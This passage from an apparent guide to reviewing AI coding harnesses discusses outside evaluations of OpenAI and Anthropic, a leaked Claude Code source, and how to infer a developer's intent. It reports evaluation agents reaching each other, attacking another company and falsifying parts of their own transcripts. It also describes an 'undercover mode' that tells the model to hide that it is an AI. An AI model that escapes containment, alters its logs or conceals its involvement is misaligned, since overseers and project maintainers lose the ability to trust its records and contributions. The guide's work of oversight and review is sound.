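At the time of the attack, Codex was publicly available and had the most extensive safety subsystem of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues compared. Someone who read all of its sandbox code and approval policy would still not have learned that OpenAI's evaluation agents could reach each other, and would have been wrong to cite the sandbox as evidence that OpenAI contained its research agents.

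METR investigated agents in an internal evaluation, not customers' sessions, and its findings include no miss rate for the Codex sandbox or the automatic reviewer. The Hugging Face incident is therefore not evidence that Codex's own safeguards are poor, and marking Codex down for it would be the same mistake in the opposite direction.

The incident does count against OpenAI's safety practice more broadly, since that includes how a company tests its systems. A reviewer can think less of how OpenAI contained evaluations in July 2026 without changing their opinion of Codex's permission logic. The incident is weaker grounds for ranking OpenAI below companies that have reported nothing, because the number of known incidents, like the number of published flaws, depends on how hard people look.

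Testing the finished model would not have helped either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose long before the final version, which is what outsiders normally test. It also says that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo Research has an interest in its conclusion because it evaluates AI systems and wants to do this work inside companies, but the timing of the incident supports that conclusion.

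### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous edition. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading the internal version of the report, rather than the published one available to outsiders.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Citing METR's agreement as support for the safeguards therefore misreads it. The main reason for the agreement will also weaken as models become more capable.

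The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Omissions can also make a company look worse, because it may withhold details of a strong safeguard to keep attackers from studying it. A reviewer who sees that material is missing should be less confident in their assessment, without guessing whether the material would make it better or worse.

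The review was still fairly light, because the three reviewers relied entirely on the internal risk report. They checked Anthropic's reasoning and examples, not the monitoring system itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check.

METR had far more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the same document, on the risks of AI systems doing AI research. Anthropic gave METR the private version and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so Anthropic could be right about the overall level of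 risk and still be wrong about how close it is to a limit it set for itself.

### What fuller access adds

The investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic used several kinds of evidence that no repository contains.

| Evidence | What it can show | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and time on site | What a record means, and why staff made a decision | METR took "PHASEONE" for a stage in the agents' project until its third visit to OpenAI, when it learned that this was an agent's name |
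| Logs | What agents did, and sometimes their reasoning | METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident |
| Incident records | Failures that the company has not published | Anthropic's internal risk report included examples missing from the public one |
| Internal configuration | Which safeguards were on, and for which systems | OpenAI has agreed to show some assessors its monitoring systems and source code |

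Access can also improve the company's own records. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents, and reported three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring, but four is a small number, and Claude may share blind spots with the related models it was checking.

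Logs warrant as much scepticism as source code. The agents at OpenAI had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. The datasets also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. The investigators had so much text to read in six days on site that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

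OpenAI still chose much of what METR saw. It invited METR back twice, once to answer questions about how it had compiled the data and once to provide a fuller set of transcripts. METR says those visits made its findings much stronger. But the agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's planned repairs. A reviewer therefore can't learn from METR's findings whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

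METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for its experiments. Its staff also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it is also a reason to look at what such a report leaves out.

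### Evaluators inside the companies

Investigations like these used to be occasional. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from agents the companies used internally, and described the pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). By the autumn, two of the four had agreed to have evaluators work on their premises.

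Anthropic was the first developer to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that a METR team now has this access because the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise.

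OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Two of them, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, have explained their terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert human control, including during internal use | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
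| Access | Similar to that of internal risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

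The other two agreements have different aims. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and also expects to test its monitors. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they compute, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but also plans to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. That seems fair, and a reviewer shouldn't count Goodfire's presence as a public audit.

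Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Transluce also states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

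Two of the limits on publication matter especially for questions about internal safety. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on released models. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers of the public version could therefore learn how well OpenAI evaluates its products but little about the models only its staff use. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

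METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redaction and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the reasoning, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

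In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on trust in this way. Cotra, who was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that other researchers can't develop them if they see only an evaluator's verdict. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because accounting has agreed standards, which this field doesn't have yet. The argument is convincing about evidence in general, but it doesn't settle which details are too dangerous to publish.

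Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges the ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in October and November, so the stronger suggestion that METR can't act as a check at all now looks overstated. The point about authority still holds, because METR can publish criticism but can't make Anthropic change anything.

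*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, offers a standard for judging these arrangements. It recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. A six-week pilot is well short of that, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. The security controls and permissions are close to what a reviewer of harness code looks for, but here they apply to the company's own agents.

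### What raters and regulators receive

Most organisations that rate developers have no such access. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and tools for businesses. The researchers recorded the same set of facts about each agent from public material, then invited the developers to correct the entries. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a safety and evaluation document) written for the agent itself and not just for the model behind it. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

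Codex and Claude Code were two of the four, so the harnesses that reviewers study most closely are also unusually well documented. However, the index measures what companies disclose, so a low score could mean that a company does no testing or that it keeps its results private. Allowing corrections helps with factual errors, but companies have little reason to volunteer embarrassing incidents.

European regulators could learn more about internal use than the public does. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send model reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These reports must include the system prompt and describe how the company uses the model, including to develop or oversee other models. But the requirement applies to each model, and a single coding harness may send that model many different prompts, including separate ones for its sub-agents. A company could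 therefore comply without handing over every prompt in its coding agent.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. It can do so when the documents it requested are not enough to judge whether a company complies, or to investigate a serious risk at European level. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

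It is less clear how far the power extends to the systems discussed here. Article 92 concerns access to the model, and a harness is separate software, so a company might argue that the article doesn't let the Commission demand harness code. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion covers an evaluation whose agents were supposed to stay isolated but attacked another company.

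Reviewers also can't tell from a lack of public reports whether the Commission has used the power. Article 78 requires it to protect trade secrets and source code, so it could examine a company's code without publishing what it found.

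## Judging intent and writing up the findings

The last of the six questions about a safeguard is why the developer built it. Reviewers also ask this about features that have little to do with safety, and they often answer too quickly because a suspicious name or comment seems to reveal the purpose. Code can show what a program does under certain conditions, but it can't establish purpose on its own because people with different aims may write the same lines. UK reviewers of Huawei's code, for instance, thought its defects came from poor engineering but couldn't rule out hostile intent.

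A reviewer who wrongly reports deception gives readers a reason to distrust everything else the developer publishes, but one who accepts every innocent explanation will miss real deception.

### From a code fragment to a purpose

A reviewer can move from a fragment of code to a claim about purpose in five steps:

1. Describe what the code does, without words like "spy" or "protect" that assume a purpose.
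2. List at least two explanations, including a dull one such as a shortcut or a leftover experiment.
3. Work out what else each explanation predicts about the code, the product and the developer's behaviour.
4. Look for evidence that fits one explanation better than the others.
5. Ask the developer a specific question, and allow time for an answer before publishing.

Evidence can't distinguish between explanations that all predict it. If a company logs its users' swear words, its code will contain a list of swear words whether the company wants to measure satisfaction or profile its customers.

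A developer's general denial is weak evidence, because a developer with something to hide would probably issue one too. A reply is worth more if it includes a detail that outsiders can check. Code comments that programmers wrote for their colleagues before a leak can be better evidence than a later statement, because they didn't expect outsiders to read them. But a comment may be out of date or explain only some of the code around it.

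### The Windsurf prompt and the Twitter labels

In February 2025, there were rumours that Windsurf, a code editor from Codeium, had a strange system prompt. Willison (2025), in *57 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, describes finding the text by searching the installed program for "cancer". It told the model that it was an expert coder who desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and that Codeium would pay $1 billion for a good job.

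Andy Zhang, a Windsurf engineer, said this text was "purely for r&d and isn't used for cascade or anything production". Cascade is Windsurf's coding agent. Zhang was replying to Willison, who had recognised a style of prompt that people once used to get better answers and wondered whether Codeium had tests showing that it still helped. Without Zhang's reply, a reader could easily have concluded that Codeium sent the text to the model in every customer's session.

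Outsiders could have tested Zhang's explanation that the prompt was left over from an experiment by checking whether the text in the program file also appeared in the requests from an ordinary session. If the prompt was in use, it should have appeared there, unless Codeium's servers put the final prompt together. Willison doesn't report such a test, so Zhang's reply is the main evidence that customers' agents never received the prompt. The discovery still supports the smaller claim that Codeium shipped experimental text to its customers by mistake.

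Twitter had a similar episode in March 2023, when it published part of the code that chooses which posts people see. Readers found a label named `author_is_elon`, along with labels for Democrats, Republicans and "power users". Many suspected Twitter of promoting posts by its owner, Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers replied that the labels were used only to collect statistics, and the company removed them from the public code.

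A reader can test that reply by tracing the label through the code to see whether it affects the score that ranks posts, as it must to promote them, or only reaches a counter for statistics. Even if the label never affected the score, the published code couldn't rule out favouritism elsewhere, because Twitter had held back parts of the system. Measurement can also have an effect, since engineers who watch a chart of their owner's reach may feel pressure to raise it.

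### Undercover mode

The most disputed file in the Claude Code leak is `undercover.ts`, which is 89 lines long in *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the source. When undercover mode is on, the harness instructs the model that it is working undercover in a public repository and must keep internal codenames, unreleased version numbers, project names and Slack channels out of its commit messages and pull requests. The model must also leave out "The phrase 'Claude Code' or any mention that you are an AI" and any line that credits Claude as an author.

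The mode works only in builds for Anthropic's staff, and the functions in the file do nothing in customers' builds. For staff, the mode is on by default unless the harness recognises the repository from a list of internal ones. Staff can force it on but not off, and they see a notice the first time it turns on automatically.

Alex Kim, an independent developer who published an analysis on the day of the leak, accepts that Anthropic might want to hide codenames but considers it another matter "to have the AI actively pretend to be human." Several commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, thought this was an overreaction and argued that the file was mainly about keeping internal names out of public code. One of them saw nothing wrong with a commit message that only describes the change.

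The table compares what the two explanations predict.

| Evidence in the file | If Anthropic only wanted to guard internal information | If Anthropic also wanted to hide its use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bans codenames and internal project names | Expected | Also expected |
| Works only in staff builds | Expected, since staff are the ones who know the codenames | Possible, if Anthropic cared only about its own contributions |
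| A comment gives codename leaks as the reason staff can't turn it off | Expected | Possible, but less likely |
| Bans "Generated with Claude Code" | Stricter than necessary | Expected |
| Bans crediting Claude Opus 4.6, a model already on sale | Stricter than necessary | Expected |

The ban on naming a public model has a fairly innocent explanation. According to a comment in the file, the model isn't told which model it is, so it can't judge whether its own name is secret, and a blanket ban is safer. That doesn't explain why the model must also leave out any mention of being an AI, since saying so would reveal no codename. The wording is compatible with the programmer having banned everything related to the tool to be safe, or having wanted staff contributions to look human.

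*Inside Claude Code* suggests the mode may have another purpose, helping Anthropic test advanced models and work with partners. The ban on unreleased version numbers is consistent with that purpose, but ordinary secrecy would explain it just as well.

Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. The article describes the mode that hides the agent's involvement but doesn't mention that it works only for staff, so a reader could think it applies to every customer. Commenters on Hacker News reported that the ordinary product adds a line crediting Claude unless the user turns it off.

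On this evidence, one purpose of the mode was very probably to guard internal information. The evidence doesn't settle whether another was to hide the use of AI, how often staff used the mode, or whether they disclosed their use of AI in some other way.

An undercover contribution affects other people in the same way whatever the developer intended. If a project bans AI contributions or requires contributors to disclose AI use, its maintainers may not know that those rules apply to it. One Hacker News commenter wanted to know where code came from to decide how sceptically to read it. A reviewer can report this harm without accusing anyone of intending it.

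### Decoy tools

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Kim found code that can add a field called `anti_distillation`, with the value `fake_tools`, to Claude Code's requests. By Kim's account, Anthropic's server responds by adding descriptions of nonexistent tools to the system prompt. Anyone who records the traffic to train a rival model would get polluted data. The feature depends on both a build-time flag and a remote one, so the source code can't show which users had it on.

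The field's name leaves little doubt about its purpose, and people mostly argue about whether that purpose is acceptable. Kim thinks readers will see either clever defence or anti-competitive behaviour, depending on their view of distillation. Kim also points out that Anthropic had sent legal threats to OpenCode, a rival harness, ten days earlier. That isn't strong evidence about the decoys, because the dispute was about access to Claude, not the training of a competing model.

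The innocent explanation is that Anthropic is protecting an expensive model from being copied. Anthropic could also argue that a copy might lack the original's safeguards, but nothing in the code Kim describes shows that this was a reason, and Kim quotes no reply from Anthropic.

The decoys' effect on ordinary users is less clear than their purpose. A commenter on Hacker News asked whether users pay for the extra text. The model might also try to call a tool that doesn't exist, which would waste the user's time. How the decoys are supposed to work is also uncertain. If the server adds the descriptions after a request has left the user's computer, someone recording the traffic there would see any effect on the model's replies but not the descriptions themselves.

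The decoys could also mislead a reviewer who extracts a list of tools by asking the model for its instructions. The list might include a tool that Anthropic made up, so each one needs checking against the source. Kim describes a second measure, in which the server replaces some of the model's text with summaries. This applies only to Anthropic's staff, so unlike the decoys, it would be wrong to report it as a feature of the customer's product.

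Both measures protect Anthropic's commercial interests and are weak evidence about its safety practice. They would matter to a safety review mainly if the decoys made the agent less reliable.

### The list of swear words

The leak also contained `userPromptKeywords.ts`, which checks users' messages for swear words and complaints such as "wtf", "this sucks" and "so frustrating". According to a PC World article quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026), the leak gave no indication of why Claude Code looks for these words or what it does with them.

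PC World was right about the reason, but it apparently misreported how matches are used. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* quotes the developer Rahat Chowdhury, who found that a match adds `is_negative: true` to Anthropic's usage data but doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

At least three explanations are worth testing:

- **Measuring satisfaction.** Anthropic wants to know whether users are more frustrated after a new release. This predicts a simple count that goes to a chart.
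- **Calming users down.** A commenter on Slashdot suspected that Claude becomes more agreeable and manipulative when a user is angry. This predicts that a match changes the prompt or the model's settings, and Chowdhury found no such effect.
- **Profiling individuals.** Anthropic wants to know which customers are rude or unhappy. This predicts some effort to judge each person correctly.

The check is too crude to judge individuals well. As another Slashdot commenter pointed out, it would count "wtf! It is working!" as negative. These errors matter less when comparing two releases, because they should affect both about equally. The crude method is therefore somewhat more consistent with measuring releases than with profiling people, although it doesn't rule out profiling.

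Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, publicly replied to Chowdhury that the company uses the signal to judge whether people are having a good experience, and displays it on a dashboard with a rude name. The reply is specific and consistent with the code, so measurement is the best explanation of the signal's purpose.

The reply doesn't settle what else Anthropic might do with the data. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, told Scientific American that the use of such information is "a separate governance question", because a company can collect it for one purpose and later use it for another. The code on a user's computer can't show how long Anthropic keeps the signal or whether anyone can link it to a particular person. Users may reasonably object to the collection even if they believe Cherny.

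### The classifier said to be for staff only

Some readers of the leak concluded that Anthropic had reserved a safety classifier for its own employees and left paying customers with weaker protection. *6 layers. 24 bash validators. Some never bypass*, an online guide to the leaked source code, labels both the classifier and auto mode as staff-only. It adds that customers' builds contain a stub, a placeholder that always reports the classifier as disabled.

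The source contains two classifiers. A comment in *source dump of claude code* names `bashClassifier.ts`, which matches shell commands against descriptions, and `yoloClassifier.ts`, which makes the safety decisions in auto mode. The guide appears to treat them as one, because the stub it describes fits the Bash classifier, but the flag it says controls the stub, `TRANSCRIPT_CLASSIFIER`, belongs to auto mode.

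Anthropic offered auto mode to customers on its Team plan on 24 March, a week before the leak, so it was not staff-only. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists it under releases 2.1.83 to 2.1.85, which came before the leaked version. A reader could have caught the mistake by checking the release notes.

The claim may be true of the Bash classifier, if the guide's description of the stub is correct, but that wouldn't mean customers were less safe. Liu and colleagues found that this classifier could approve a command before the user had answered the permission prompt, which removed a human check. Customers without the classifier would have kept that check, however useful it was. Anthropic may also have been testing the classifier on staff first, or avoiding the cost and delay of an extra model call for every customer. We can't tell which explanation is right from the source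 code alone, and to learn who had better protection we would need to compare harmful actions with and without the classifier.

Two accounts of auto mode also appear to conflict, but both can be true. Anthropic says the fixed parts of the classifier's prompt are "the same for everyone", while Liu and colleagues found separate permissions templates for staff and customers. The source code has a shared base prompt as well as the two templates, and Anthropic describes a fixed text with slots for each organisation's policy, so the staff template may fill those slots with Anthropic's own rules. Liu and colleagues also found a setting that makes a staff build use the customers' template, which would let employees test what customers get.

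In August, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was the default for all internal use of Claude Code and for new sessions on several customer plans. That weakens the accusation that the company keeps its best safeguards for itself, at least for this classifier, but it doesn't show what employees were using in March.

### A generous inference about resumed sessions

Reviewers should test favourable claims about intent in the same way. When a user resumes a closed session, Claude Code restores the conversation but not the permissions the user granted for that session. Liu and colleagues call this "a deliberate safety-conservative design choice" that keeps old decisions about trust from carrying over into a changed situation.

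They also report that the harness keeps these permissions only in memory and never writes them to the saved conversation. A programmer who had never thought about stale permissions would get the same result by not writing code to save them. The word "session" might also have its usual meaning, since users who want a lasting permission can save a rule in their settings.

Some evidence suggests that the developers deliberately left permissions out of the saved conversation. It includes several other kinds of data, such as records of earlier versions of files, so the developers saved what they wanted to restore. But they had an obvious practical reason to save those records, and may have had no such reason to save permissions. A comment explaining the omission, or a test that fails if an old permission returns, would be much stronger evidence.

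Omitting the permissions is protective whether it was deliberate or accidental, so a reviewer can credit Claude Code with the protection but needs more evidence to credit Anthropic with foresight. The reason for the omission also affects how long the protection is likely to last, because a developer who omitted permissions by accident might add them later for convenience, without realising that anyone relied on their absence.

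### How far a clue should move a verdict

Simple arithmetic can show how much a single clue is worth. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks that a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then finds that its harness has no sandbox. Assume, purely for illustration, that 30% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones lack a sandbox. The rule for updating is:

new odds of careful = old odds × (share of careful developers with the clue ÷ share of careless developers with the clue)

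With these figures:

1 × (0.30 ÷ 0.60) = 0.5

Odds of 0.5 to 1 equal a probability of one in three. Out of 100 careful and 100 careless developers, 30 careful and 60 careless ones have no sandbox, so 30 of those 90 are careful, which is also one in three.

The missing sandbox therefore lowers the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to 33%. That is a real change, but far from proof of carelessness. The evidence would be weaker if careful developers often went without a sandbox, and six of the eleven harnesses compared earlier have no isolation of their own. If 50% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones had no sandbox, the probability would fall only to about 45%.

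Reviewers can exaggerate the result by counting one fact several times. Suppose the reviewer also notices that the documentation has no page on sandbox settings and that the repository has no sandbox tests. Treating these as two more independent clues of the same strength would halve the odds twice more:

1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

That is a probability of about 11%. But a developer without a sandbox has no sandbox to document or test, whether it is careful or not. All 90 developers in the example would show the same gaps, and 30 of them would still be careful, so the correct probability is still 33%.

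Clues can also overlap only partly. Suppose the harness has no setting to limit network access either. The relevant question is how common this is among developers who already lack a sandbox. If it is true of 80% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones, 24 careful and 54 careless developers remain, and the probability falls only slightly:

24 ÷ (24 + 54) ≈ 31%

| What the reviewer counts | Chance that the developer is careful |
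|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| No sandbox | 33% |
| No sandbox, counted three times by mistake | 11% |
| No sandbox and no network limit, with the overlap taken into account | 31% |

News coverage can also make one source look like several. Scientific American quotes Kim's post on undercover mode, and the Hacker News thread discusses the same post. A reviewer who cites all three as independent support is relying mostly on Kim's reading of a short file.

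Nobody knows the real percentages for most clues, so a reviewer shouldn't publish a figure such as 31% as if it were a measurement. The calculation is useful because the reviewer has to estimate how often careful developers do the same thing. A reviewer who can't estimate this even roughly has little basis for treating the clue as a sign of carelessness.

### The form of a written finding

A finding should let another person check the facts and disagree with the interpretation. The example below, on undercover mode, gives separate confidence levels for the code, its use and its purpose because the evidence for each differs greatly.

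| Part | Model finding |
|---|---|
| Claim | The source of Claude Code 2.1.88 includes a mode for staff builds that instructs the model not to mention AI in commit messages or pull requests, except in approved internal repositories. |
| Version | 2.1.88, released on 30 or 31 March 2026. The finding doesn't cover later versions. |
| Evidence | The file `undercover.ts`, read in an unofficial copy of the leaked source. Commenters on Hacker News quoted the same instructions from another copy. |
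| Confidence | High that the instructions are in the source. Moderate that staff builds used them, since nobody outside has examined one. High that guarding internal information was a purpose. Low on whether hiding the use of AI was another. |
| Rival explanations | A blanket ban to prevent leaks of codenames; a wish to make staff contributions look human; tests of unreleased models in public projects. |
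| Effect | Maintainers of public projects may not learn that AI wrote a contribution, even if their rules require disclosure. |
| Developer's reply | Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. |
| What would change the verdict | An internal discussion that explains the ban on mentioning AI; a staff policy that requires disclosure by other means; evidence that staff builds never turned the mode on. |

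A reviewer who contacts the developer should record the exact question and the date in the same row as the reply. "Why does the mode forbid any mention of AI, as well as codenames?" is a better question than "Is Claude Code deceptive?", because the answer could help the reviewer choose between the explanations. If the developer doesn't answer, the reviewer should note that in the finding without treating silence as an admission, since companies ignore questions for many reasons.

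The summary sentence needs as much care as the table, because many readers will see nothing else.

| Wording | Example | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | "Anthropic secretly makes Claude pretend to be human in open-source projects." | Gives no version, implies that the mode affects every user, and presents one disputed purpose as a fact |
| Also bad | "Undercover mode is a harmless feature that protects codenames." | Ignores the ban on mentioning AI and its effect on maintainers |
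| Good | "Claude Code 2.1.88 contains a mode, for Anthropic's staff only, that instructs the model not to mention AI in public contributions. Comments in the code refer to protecting internal names. The ban goes further than that requires, and Anthropic has not explained why." | Separates the code from its purpose and states what is still unknown |

The reviewer should check the last clause of the good wording on the day of publication, because Anthropic may have given an explanation that the reviewer missed. If it has, the reviewer should quote the explanation and reconsider their confidence. If Anthropic gives an explanation after publication, the reviewer should add it with a date and leave the original wording visible so readers can see what changed.
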